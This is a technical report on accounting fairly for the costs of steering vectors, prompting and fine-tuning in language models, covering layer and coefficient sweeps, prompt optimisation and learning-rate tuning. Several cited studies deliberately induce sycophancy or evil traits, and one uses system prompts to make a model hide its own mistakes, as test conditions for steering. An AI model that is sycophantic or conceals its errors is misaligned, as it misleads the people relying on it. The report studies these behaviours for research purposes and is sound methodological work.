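# Fair cost accounting when comparing steering, prompting and fine-tuning

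## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning, and what it takes to produce each

Steering, prompting and fine-tuning are three ways to change the behaviour of a trained large language model. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Prompting places an instruction before the user's text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. In this report, a *control* is the steering vector, prompt or set of fine-tuned weights used to change one behaviour. The three methods can often serve the same purpose, so anyone choosing among them will want to compare their costs, and the result depends heavily on which costs are counted.

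Suppose a developer wants to make Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google with about nine billion parameters, less sycophantic. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as agreeing with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is correct. In a typical test question, a user introduces herself as a language researcher, complains that private firms have too much influence over her field, and offers two answers. One matches her view, and a sycophantic model leans towards it for that reason.

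### Steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector of a few thousand numbers, and these vectors are the activations. Steering adds one more vector to them, usually at a single layer. The cheapest vector to obtain is one that nobody trains. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give the recipe, known as difference-in-means:

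1. Collect N contrastive pairs. Both members of pair i share a prompt, but one ends in a response that shows the behaviour and the other in a response that does not. In a multiple-choice test the responses are simply the letters of the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic answer.
2. Run the model on both members and read the activation at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Call the results aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻.
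3. Average the differences: v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).
4. While the model answers a new question, add the vector to the activation h at that layer: h ← h + αv.

Because v points towards sycophancy, a positive coefficient α makes the model more sycophantic and a negative one makes it less so. Hundia and colleagues used 300 training pairs per behaviour, which required 600 forward passes and no training. Each pass yields activations at every layer, so computing a vector for each layer takes almost no extra compute.

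Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards sycophancy and, at the best layer and coefficient, raised the share of sycophantic answers from 0.54 to 0.78 on 50 test questions. Kelkar and colleagues steered the larger Gemma 2 27B away from sycophancy, using a vector made from about 2,000 pairs, and cut a sycophancy rate of roughly 60% by 8.9 percentage points. Neither group measured a reduction in the 9B model, and they used different questions, so it is uncertain how much steering would reduce sycophancy in that model.

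The recipe has many variants. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), activation addition, an early method, used a single contrast pair, and its successor, contrastive activation addition, averages over many. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes pairs that end in the same answer token, with the activation read one token earlier, so that the difference reflects the behaviour and not the answer letter. Some researchers also rescale v to length one. Kelkar and colleagues do this and use a coefficient of −2000, while Hundia and colleagues do not rescale v and try values from 1 to 10. Coefficients from different papers are therefore not comparable.

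Pairs take more work to produce when the answers are free text. Hundia and colleagues had the model answer each question twice, once under a system prompt that told it to show the behaviour and once under a prompt for the opposite. Their 128 training pairs therefore required 256 full generations, and someone had to write the two prompts before any vector could be computed.

An experimenter can also train a steering vector by gradient descent, which takes more compute. The model's weights stay frozen while the experimenter adds a trial vector to the activations and adjusts it, step by step, to maximise Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), the log-probability that the steered model gives to a desired response y to the question x. Every step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, call the results fine-tuned steering vectors and find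 them more effective than computed ones.

A vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the encoder as z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and the decoder as x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec. Here x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction, and z a much longer vector with one entry per feature. Each feature's row of W_dec is a direction in activation space that can replace v. A developer can use a released SAE without training one, but must still find a sycophancy feature among tens of thousands. Automatic labels are only partly helpful. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) grades the default descriptions of the sycophantic features it identifies on a scale from adequate to inadequate.

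### Prompting

A prompt for the same purpose might tell the model to assess each claim on its merits, even when the user has stated an opinion. The developer doesn't need to access the model's weights or activations, or change them directly. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also counts worked examples in the prompt as prompt steering.

Writing one draft of a prompt takes almost no work, whether a person or another language model writes it. Jørgensen and Hansen had GPT-4o-mini write prompts such as "You are a language model that must always incorporate the concept of baseball". However, the prompt lengthens the input of every request, so each request takes more computation.

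### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs user messages paired with the responses the developer wants, such as polite disagreement with a mistaken user. Training raises the probability of those responses. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, about nine billion in this case.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) writes the adapted weight matrix as W + BA, where W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, with a small rank r. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Compute does not fall in proportion, because each training step still runs the whole model.

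Trained steering is similar to fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer, the same for every input, and compared it with a rank-8 LoRA on 17 tasks and 18 models. Mean accuracy was 0.746 for the vectors and 0.745 for LoRA, compared with 0.620 for the untouched models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had 0.04 million trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. The tasks mostly tested reasoning and knowledge, so the result may not carry over to sycophancy. But it suggests that the labels "steering" and "fine-tuning" are poor guides to what a method takes to produce. A trained steering vector needs example responses, backward passes and training settings, much as LoRA does, while a difference-in-means vector needs only forward passes and an average.

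### The cost of a control

Making one candidate is only a part of the expense. The full cost of any control is a sum:

total = data + derivation + search + validation + failed attempts + engineering time + (requests × running cost per request)

Data is the cost of the examples, whether people write them or a model generates them. Derivation is the cost of the compute used to produce one candidate control, excluding the examples because they are already counted under data. Search is the cost of trying other settings, such as layers and coefficients for a vector, wordings for a prompt or learning rates for LoRA. Validation is the cost of checking, on fresh questions, that the chosen control changes the behaviour and does not damage the model in other ways. Failed attempts are the cost of controls that were produced and then discarded. Engineering time is the labour of building and maintaining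 the control and the tools around it. Running cost per request is the extra compute that the control adds each time the model answers, and it is the only term that grows with use.

The terms come in different units (API fees, GPU-hours, working days), so adding them up requires converting them to a common one, normally money. The identity then gives the number of requests after which a control that is expensive to make pays for itself. If control 1 has one-off costs F₁ and running cost r₁ per request, and control 2 has higher one-off costs F₂ but a lower running cost r₂, their totals are equal after (F₂ − F₁)/(r₁ − r₂) requests. Below that number, control 1 has the lower total cost.

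Few published figures include every cost. Each has a *cost boundary*, the line between the costs it includes and those it leaves out. Kelkar and colleagues, for example, tested their purpose-built sycophancy vector alongside ready-made vectors from a public library for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. On Gemma 2 27B, three of these role vectors achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on the model's preference for the agreeing answer. If the boundary includes only work done for sycophancy, the role vectors required no data or derivation. A wider boundary would also include the work of making the library. Both boundaries include the coefficient search, because the researchers tuned each vector's coefficient on sycophancy questions.

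### AxBench

Cost figures mean little unless the methods also work. The most widely used shared test is *AxBench*, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built to compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same footing. The task is to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. There are 500 concepts for each of four test sites, two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, at under $0.00006 each, and the model under test wrote those without it. Even if GPT-4o-mini wrote all 144 at that price, they would cost less than one US cent, but this figure covers only the data.

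An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it also ranges from 0 to 2. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so a vector strong enough to force the concept into the answer still scores zero if it makes the text gibberish.

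| Method | Average over all four sites | Gemma-2-2B, mean of two layers | Gemma-2-9B, mean of two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. ReFT-r1 is a steering vector that Wu and colleagues train jointly to detect and induce the concept. The steering methods fell behind even though their coefficient was selected separately for each concept. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but the researchers only had the resources to test it on Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts, which is slight evidence of how resource-intensive it is.

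Prompting is level with LoReFT on Gemma-2-2B and far ahead of every other method on Gemma-2-9B, so its lead comes from the larger model. These are 2025 results on models from 2024, and the ranking may well be different on newer models, since it changes this much between two sizes of one family.

AxBench also scores methods on adding a topic, whereas the developer with the sycophantic model wants to suppress a habit. Heyman and Vandeputte tested somewhat closer behaviours, though they also induced them rather than suppressing them. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or hallucinating, and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. A single-layer difference-in-means vector was again well behind prompting, scoring between 28.9 and 34.8 for the presence of the trait, depending on the model, while prompting scored between 71.6 and 95.7.

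In later work on AxBench, some trained vectors have outscored prompting. Bao and colleagues trained a vector that acts on only four tokens of the user's prompt. It scored 0.803 against prompting's 0.698 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but 0.905 against 1.075 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-32B it scored 1.102 against 1.060, though that test covered only 100 concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at others, so their method intervenes at all layers and varies the strength from token to token. It beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models, with 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model and 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model, but the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

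SAE results have also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose and label features, and came close to AxBench's LoRA score but not to the prompting score.

A steering vector's performance can depend heavily on how it is trained. Bao and colleagues list two vectors for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with the same training objective. The one trained with its coefficient fixed at 1 scored 0.024. The other, trained with varying coefficients and then used with a selected one, scored 0.788. Anyone who reports the second score with only the resources used for a single training run leaves out the work of finding a procedure that succeeds.

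Difference-in-means has not shared in these gains, and both newer comparisons reuse its 2025 score of 0.322 at that layer. The vector that takes a few hundred forward passes to produce is therefore not one of the vectors that rival prompting, and the little compute it needs is weak evidence of what those vectors need. The best-scoring form of Heyman and Vandeputte's method trains on the activations that a steering prompt produces, so its data and derivation require a prompt that already works.

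## The search over layers and steering coefficients

Computing a difference-in-means vector takes a few hundred forward passes, but experimenters must still choose a layer and a coefficient before they can steer with it. With a poor choice, the vector either does nothing or ruins the model's text. Experimenters usually run a sweep, in which they steer the model at many settings, have it answer the same validation prompts at each one, and keep the setting that scores best. The model often generates far more text during the sweep than it did when they computed the vector.

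### Why a vector needs a layer and a coefficient

The choice of layer matters because a model represents a behaviour more clearly at some layers than at others. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, observed this in three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built vectors to make the models ask for clarification, or list the possible answers, when a question could refer to several people or objects in the picture. Their pairs were multiple-choice, so a vector might encode the answer letter instead of the behaviour. In the early layers, the activations separated well by letter along the vector's direction. Between layers 12 and 16, separation by behaviour became nearly perfect and separation by letter fell to chance. A vector from an early layer may therefore carry little of the behaviour. But the behaviour was still almost perfectly separable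 at layers 20 to 24, so this kind of test can rule out some layers but not identify the best of the rest.

The coefficient must be large enough to change the model's behaviour but small enough to keep its text coherent. In one example, Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 25 towards accepting correction from humans. The model answered fluently with a coefficient of 2, but repeated one question over and over with a coefficient of 10. The LLM judge still gave the repetitive answer 3 on a scale from −5 to 5, where 5 is the strongest form of the behaviour. A search based only on the behaviour score could therefore select a coefficient that produces gibberish. To prevent this, they also scored fluency, and required at least 29 of the 32 validation responses to be acceptably fluent. With one type of vector on Llama-3.1-8B, no coefficient met this requirement at eight of the 22 layers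 they tried.

Choosing the layer and the coefficient one at a time is risky because activations differ in size from layer to layer, so a coefficient that is too weak at one layer can be too strong at another. Some researchers avoid choosing a layer by steering at all of them. However, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that the computation needed to find the best combination of separate coefficients grows exponentially with the number of layers. Five candidate values at each of 22 layers would give 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion, combinations. In practice, researchers who steer at every layer use one coefficient for all of them.

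### Counting the generations

For one behaviour on one model, a full sweep requires

generations = layers × coefficients × validation prompts × token-position options

The last factor covers choices about tokens. An experimenter can add the vector at every token, including those in the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates, and can also compare vectors taken from activations at different tokens. If the experimenter fixes these choices in advance, the factor is 1.

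Hundia and colleagues swept layers 10 to 31 with coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which makes 22 × 5 = 110 steered runs per behaviour. In the multiple-choice test, each run covered 50 validation questions, for a total of 5,500 one-letter answers, compared with the 600 forward passes that produced the vectors. In the open-ended test, each run covered 32 validation prompts, for a total of 3,520 full responses. That is about 14 times the 256 responses generated for the 128 contrastive pairs used to build the vector. Each response in the sweep received two scores, which required 7,040 calls to the judge.

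They also compared three ways to build the vector from open-ended text: using the average activation over the response, the activation at the last token of the response, or the activation at the last token of the prompt. Sweeping all three brings the total to 10,560 responses per behaviour and model. Building the third vector takes 256 forward passes over the prompts and no responses, but its sweep still takes 3,520 responses.

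The ratio of 14 is only a rough guide to relative compute, because it compares numbers of responses and longer responses take more compute. Hundia and colleagues allocate 5 GPU-hours to each model, behaviour and method, but this figure combines the search with the other work.

The numbers are much larger in Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues' *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They used system prompts to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes or dismiss distressed users, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. For honesty, they trained a linear classifier on 100 responses, one honest and one dishonest for each of 50 scenarios, and took the vector's direction from the classifier's weights.

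They then swept all 80 layers. They tested three variants of steering, with five coefficient values for the ordinary fixed-coefficient kind and seven for each of two variants that intervene only on tokens the classifier places on the wrong side of its boundary. That makes 19 values. Herbster and colleagues give no total, so the following products assume a full grid, with every coefficient tried at every layer on every prompt:

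- Honesty: 80 × 19 × 112 prompts = 170,240 responses.
- Compassion: 80 × 19 × 40 prompts = 60,800 responses.

They report results for steering every token and for steering only the generated ones. With both options, the full grid for this one model comes to 462,080 responses. Much of that total is needed only to compare methods, so a developer who wants a single control would not have to generate it. But even the ordinary variant, for honesty alone and with one token-position option, takes 80 × 5 × 112 = 44,800 responses, or 448 for each response used to build the vector.

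Scoring the responses adds to the compute used in the search. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model larger than the model under test, scores every response once for the trait and once for coherence. It can write up to 4,096 tokens when scoring an answer for honesty, while the answer is limited to 1,024.

Whether to steer every token or only the generated ones is worth testing at least once. With the same layer and coefficient, fixed-coefficient steering raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100 when applied to every token, but only to 38 when applied to generated tokens alone. Steering every token also worked better for compassion, and for both traits on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, though a developer who relies on these results could reasonably skip the comparison and halve the sweep.

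### Smaller searches

Other researchers search far less. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyme, on two models of seven and eight billion parameters. They used a coarse-to-fine search:

1. Take two candidate layers, 16 and 20, from earlier work.
2. At each layer, try coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five questions.
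3. Keep the layer and coefficient with the strongest style among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.
4. At that layer, try values in steps of 0.1, from 0.5 below the chosen coefficient to 0.5 above it.
5. Stop at any point if a setting reaches 90 for style with coherence of at least 75.

The coarse stage takes 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 responses. The fine stage adds ten new values, or another 50 responses if it also uses five questions, so the search takes about 100 responses per style at most. The training data for each vector began as 5,000 responses before filtering, so the search generated about one-fiftieth as much text as the training data. For Hundia and colleagues, it generated 14 times as much. Finding a setting therefore doesn't always take more work than making the vector. The ratio depends on how much text researchers generate for each, which they choose more or less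 freely.

A small search makes failure harder to interpret. Some of the 36 vectors produced little of the intended style at their selected setting, and others produced incoherent text. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that many styles cannot be steered reliably. They may be right, but they tried only two layers, so a bad vector looks the same as a good vector applied at the wrong layer. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's shortfall against prompting in earlier comparisons to the data used to build the vectors and the choice of layer. Their results are consistent with this, but they also changed the data, behaviours and models, so it is uncertain how much the layer sweep contributed.

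Riedler and colleagues split the search into two stages. They first steered at each layer with coefficients of +1 and −1, and picked the layer with the largest difference in behaviour between the two. They then tried eight coefficient sizes at that layer. For L layers and C coefficients, this method takes 2L + C runs instead of L × C. With the 22 layers and five coefficients of Hundia and colleagues, it would take 49 runs instead of 110. The method assumes that the layer that responds most at a coefficient of 1 is also the best layer at the coefficient eventually chosen.

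The number of runs still multiplied in the second stage, because Riedler and colleagues tuned the coefficient separately for each combination of three models, two datasets, two ways of building the vector, two numbers of steered layers and three pairings of prompt and steering direction. They had to select 72 coefficients, which took 576 runs, or 172,800 responses if each run used the whole development set of 300 questions.

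The table shows the size of each search for one behaviour, one model and one token-position option.

| Search | Layers | Coefficients | Prompts per setting | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues, fixed-coefficient steering for honesty | 80 | 5 | 112 | 44,800 if the grid is full |
| Hundia and colleagues, open-ended text | 22 | 5 | 32 | 3,520 |
| Riedler and colleagues, one prompt and steering direction | all, then one | 2, then 8 | 300 | 600 per layer, plus 2,400 |
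| Subbiah and colleagues | 2, then 1 | 5, then 10 more | 5 | about 100 |

Even a search over the coefficient alone can be slow. Hsu and colleagues steered every layer with one shared coefficient, so they didn't need to search over layers, and their steering datasets had only ten examples per task. The grid search took an average of 3,623 seconds per task, about an hour, for Qwen2.5-7B on an A40 graphics processor. For Llama-3.1-70B on an H200, it took 10,604 seconds, or nearly three hours. Generation presumably took most of that time, since each candidate coefficient required new responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Their method instead learns the coefficient from example completions, which took under four minutes on every model.

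Hsu and colleagues tested how their method and two forms of fine-tuning, including LoRA, improved as the dataset grew from 10 to 100 and then 450 examples. They left ordinary steering out of the larger tests because grid search scales poorly with dataset size. If search time grows in proportion to the dataset, 100 examples would take about ten hours per task on Qwen2.5-7B. Their results therefore show how much fine-tuning improves with more data but include no comparable figure for ordinary steering.

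To save time, Hsu and colleagues also tried selecting the coefficient without generating any text. They chose the shared coefficient that best predicted the example completions. Average accuracy was 49.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, against 65.1% with grid search, and 47.6% on Llama-3.1-70B, against 74.4%. They suggest that this criterion favours the particular completions in the dataset, even though many others can count as correct.

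### Choosing the layer before steering

The evidence is better for a shortcut in the search over layers. Hundia and colleagues rank the layers by the discriminability index d′, computed from the training activations, and steer only at the highest-ranked ones. Braun had introduced this index to predict how well steering with a given dataset would work at one fixed layer.

The steering vector v runs from the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. If μ is the point halfway between the two averages, each training activation a has a position along the line that joins them:

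κ = 2 (a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

The scaling puts the average of the examples with the behaviour at κ = +1 and the average of the others at κ = −1. The index compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

Here κ⁺ and κ⁻ are the positions of the two groups. Their means are +1 and −1 by construction, so the numerator is always 2 and d′ is 2 divided by the typical spread. A spread of 0.5 gives d′ = 4, with little overlap between the groups. A spread of 1 gives d′ = 2, and many examples then lie closer to the other group's mean. Ranking every layer requires no further forward passes, because the activations were already computed to build the vector.

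Hundia and colleagues tried all five coefficients at the top-ranked layer (5 runs) or at the top three layers (15 runs), and compared the result with the full sweep of 110 runs. To calculate the share of the best gain recovered, they divided the improvement over the unsteered model at the selected layer by the improvement at the best layer in the full sweep. The table gives medians over five behaviours and three models.

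| Where the vector's activations come from | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Using d′ to choose three layers removes 86% of the runs and usually loses little performance. This is strong evidence that an exhaustive layer sweep is often unnecessary for difference-in-means vectors, the only kind Hundia and colleagues tested. For sycophancy on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the 15 runs reached the same multiple-choice accuracy as the full sweep, 0.78. In open-ended text, with vectors averaged over the response, they reached a sycophancy score of 0.84, compared with 0.89 at the best layer and 0.35 without steering.

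The medians don't show some poor results, most of which came from vectors taken from the last token of the response. On Qwen3.5-9B, three layers ranked by d′ raised the sycophancy score from 0.39 to 0.52, while the best layer raised it to 0.84. For this and two other behaviours, d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. Multiple choice also gave some poor results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with the highest d′ lowered the sycophancy score from 0.86 without steering to 0.82, although the aim was to raise it.

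A developer who runs only the 15 settings can't tell whether a much better layer exists. Their result depends on how well d′ works for their one behaviour and model, so it may differ from the median. They would notice if steering made the outcome worse than the unsteered model's, but not if a moderate improvement fell well short of the best one.

The d′ index is useful for comparing layers within one type of vector, but it is a poor guide to which type to build. Its highest value was 29.3 for vectors from the last prompt token and 6.9 for vectors averaged over the response, yet the top-ranked layer recovered less of the possible gain with the last-prompt-token vectors.

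Even with the shortcut, the search can still be more work than building the vector. Fifteen runs on 32 prompts produce 480 responses, nearly twice the 256 in the training pairs. Searching only the top layer reduces this to 160 responses but makes the choice less reliable.

Hundia and colleagues describe two other recent shortcuts. Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts which layers to steer using the logit lens, which shows the token the model would output if a layer's activations were its final ones. This requires a known correct token, so it suits behaviours expressed in a single word. According to Hundia and colleagues, it is not feasible for sycophancy or open-ended text. *When Is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to reduce the search over steering strengths, but not over layers. Since d′ reduces only the number of layers,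 combining it with this classifier could in principle multiply the savings.

### What carries over to the next behaviour or model

The size of the sweep would hardly matter if a setting found once worked everywhere. Herbster and colleagues argue that the sweep takes modest effort in any case. They found the strongest effects in the middle layers, so a new sweep can concentrate there. They used the same ranges of coefficients for honesty, compassion and toxicity. They consider a small set of test prompts sufficient because effects differ between layers by much more than the measurement error at any one setting.

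The argument about middle layers is partly convincing. A band from 25% to 60% of the model's depth would have included the best layers of both models tested, and would have cut the sweep of Llama-3.3-70B from 80 layers to 29. But two models are weak evidence for any particular band.

Reusing a range of coefficients saves less. The experimenter doesn't have to find a sensible range but still has to search within it, because the best value can differ by trait. On Llama, the best fixed coefficient was 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion. The ranges may also have been too narrow. When Herbster and colleagues steered every token for honesty, they selected a coefficient for each of three variants on two models, and five of the six were the largest value in their range. A larger coefficient might have done better, so a careful developer would have extended those sweeps.

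A small test set is probably enough to discard bad layers, but choosing between good ones is harder because noise affects which setting appears best.

The best layers did not carry over between the two models. They were at about 29–40% of the depth of Llama-3.3-70B and about 50% of the depth of Qwen3.6-27B. Scaling Llama's best honesty layer, 26 of 80, to Qwen's 64 layers would give layer 21, but the sweep selected layer 32. Herbster and colleagues conclude that each new model needs its own sweep or another way to validate the layer. A wrong guess can do severe damage with fixed-coefficient steering, which restored the most compassion on Llama at layer 29 but made the output far less coherent at higher coefficients beyond layer 30. The two variants that intervene only on some tokens worked over a wider range of settings, so a coarser search is enough for them.

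In the multiple-choice test of Hundia and colleagues, the best layers of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, all fell between 11 and 18, except for one at layer 20. Riedler and colleagues chose a single set of layers for three vision-language models of about eight billion parameters by averaging results over the models and two datasets. Either dataset alone would have led to the same layers. It is less clear how much better each model would have done with its own layers, and steering by itself had only limited effects in their tests. It is therefore reasonable to start a search from a layer that worked in a model of similar size, but these results don't give a strong reason to skip the search.

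Reversing the direction of steering also requires a new search, at least over coefficients. The developer who wants less sycophancy would need one, because Hundia and colleagues only tried positive coefficients, which increase it. The layer ranking by d′ is the same in both directions, but the best coefficient may differ in magnitude. Riedler and colleagues tuned the two signs separately. In their clarification task, with one steered layer and an instruction in the prompt, the best coefficients for the three models were 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to promote the behaviour, and −4.0, −2.5 and −2.0 to suppress it. In another case, every negative value they tried made more than 5% of the responses degenerate into repetition, which was their limit, so they had to accept a setting that exceeded it.

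Finally, a setting tuned on one task may not suit another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their coefficients on short general questions and then had the steered models write summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, and a few became stronger. They used a different judge and scale for the new tasks, which may account for part of the change. A developer can avoid the problem by running the sweep on the kind of prompts the control will be used with, but a control with several uses may then need several sweeps.

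## Tuning prompts and fine-tuning runs, and what an equal tuning budget means

The need to tune a steering vector is hard to overlook, because a badly tuned vector plainly fails. Prompts and fine-tuning runs need tuning too, but a first attempt at either often works moderately well, so researchers can stop there. They may then compare a tuned steering vector with an untuned prompt or fine-tuned model, and part of the difference in scores comes from the tuning.

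### Searching for a prompt

A person who writes a prompt by hand drafts it, reads some of the model's responses and rewrites it. A draft may take a minute to write, but testing ten drafts on 32 validation prompts takes 320 responses, the same as testing ten steering coefficients at one layer. If nobody records the discarded drafts, the published prompt seems to have taken almost no tuning.

A prompt's wording can matter a good deal. In *Grounded in Reality* (2025), an automatic optimiser revised a handwritten prompt over 30 iterations and raised the average reward on 100 calibration examples from 2.69 to 3.07. If it scored every example at each iteration, the search took 3,000 responses. The prompt was meant to generate responses for a later round of reinforcement learning, and the gain did not last through that training. The 7B-parameter model reached a reward of 3.214 when trained with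 the optimised prompt and 3.272 with the handwritten one. The 32B model reached 3.166 and 3.145, respectively.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser whose search is easier to count. They measure it in rollouts, where one rollout is a single run of the system on one example, plus the scoring of the result. The optimiser works like this:

1. Score the starting prompt on a validation set.
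2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, favouring those that do best on at least some validation examples. Run it on a small batch of training examples.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, and have it propose a revision.
4. Run the revision on the same batch. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
5. Repeat until the rollout budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation score.

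A rejected revision takes two rollouts per example in the batch, and an accepted one also takes one rollout per validation example. If the batch has 3 examples and the validation set has 100, a rejected revision takes 6 rollouts and an accepted one takes 106. Validating accepted prompts can therefore use much of the budget, leaving less for finding better ones.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model's weights, and gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 6% higher on average over six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Because the 6% is an average, GEPA's gain may have been different on the task where it saved the most rollouts. Its smallest search used about 690 rollouts (24,000 / 35), which is few for reinforcement learning but more than the 480 responses in Hundia and colleagues' three-layer shortcut for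 tuning a steering vector.

Rollouts are also an incomplete measure of compute. As Agrawal and colleagues define them, they exclude GRPO's backward passes and the calls in which a language model rewrites the prompt. *P^2O* (2026), which combines prompt search with GRPO, uses a stricter count. It caps the prompt search at 10,000 rollouts per epoch (one pass through the training data), including the small batches, the rewriting calls and all validation runs. With 5,000 training examples, that is two rollouts per example. The combined method uses another six per example to train the weights, so the matching baseline is GRPO with eight rollouts per example. This matches compute only approximately, because a rewriting call to Kimi-K2, a very large model, counts as one rollout, the same as a short answer from the model being trained.

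More prompt search doesn't always produce a better result. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compares a method that alternates between GEPA and reinforcement learning with a pipeline that runs GEPA once and then trains the weights. The pipeline might have lost only because it had less prompt search, so the researchers reran it with the alternating method's full prompt-search budget. On a difficult fact-verification task, the pipeline's accuracy was 18.7% with its standard budget and 18.5% with the larger one, while the alternating method's was 22.9%. This is one task, and the accuracies were measured after weight training, so the result is weak evidence of how soon prompt search stops helping elsewhere. But the rerun directly tests whether the smaller search budget explained the pipeline's loss, and comparisons of steering with prompting rarely include such a test.

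The same experiments suggest that a prompt works best with the weights it was optimised for. The model trained by the alternating method reached 21.2% with its own prompt, but only 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the original model. A developer who fine-tunes a model after finding a good prompt may therefore need to optimise the prompt again.

### Searching for a fine-tuning run

The most important setting in fine-tuning is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and training becomes unstable. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) measured the effect on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. LoRA averaged 55.23 at the lowest learning rate tried and 79.66 at 0.0001. Some LoRA variants needed rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than LoRA's to do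 comparably well, and LoRA typically needs rates 10 to 100 times higher than full fine-tuning. Giving every method the same learning rate therefore favours whichever method happens to suit that rate.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) collected 64 papers on LoRA variants for *Learning Rate Matters* and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and that only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Some of these papers report large gains, such as 37.2% on commonsense reasoning for DoRA. Many of the papers that did tune gave only their best result, so a reader can't tell whether the search range was wide enough to include each method's best setting.

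Lee and colleagues then tuned LoRA and nine variants on models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, their best scores were within 1–2% of one another. In one test, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics with learning rates across a thousandfold range, running each setting three times, and the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of one another. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for PiSSA, a variant that starts training from the main components of the original weights. In theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the steepest curvature of the training loss, and Lee and colleagues measured steeper curvature for PiSSA. A comparison at PiSSA's best rate would have shown a real difference in scores, but only because that rate is too low for LoRA.

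These experiments compare forms of fine-tuning, but the lesson also applies to comparing fine-tuning with steering vectors. Hsu and colleagues tried 20 coefficients per task for ordinary steering and chose the best. For LoRA, they used a single learning rate, 0.003, across all 11 tasks and all four models. They did tune LoRA a little, by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from up to eight epochs.

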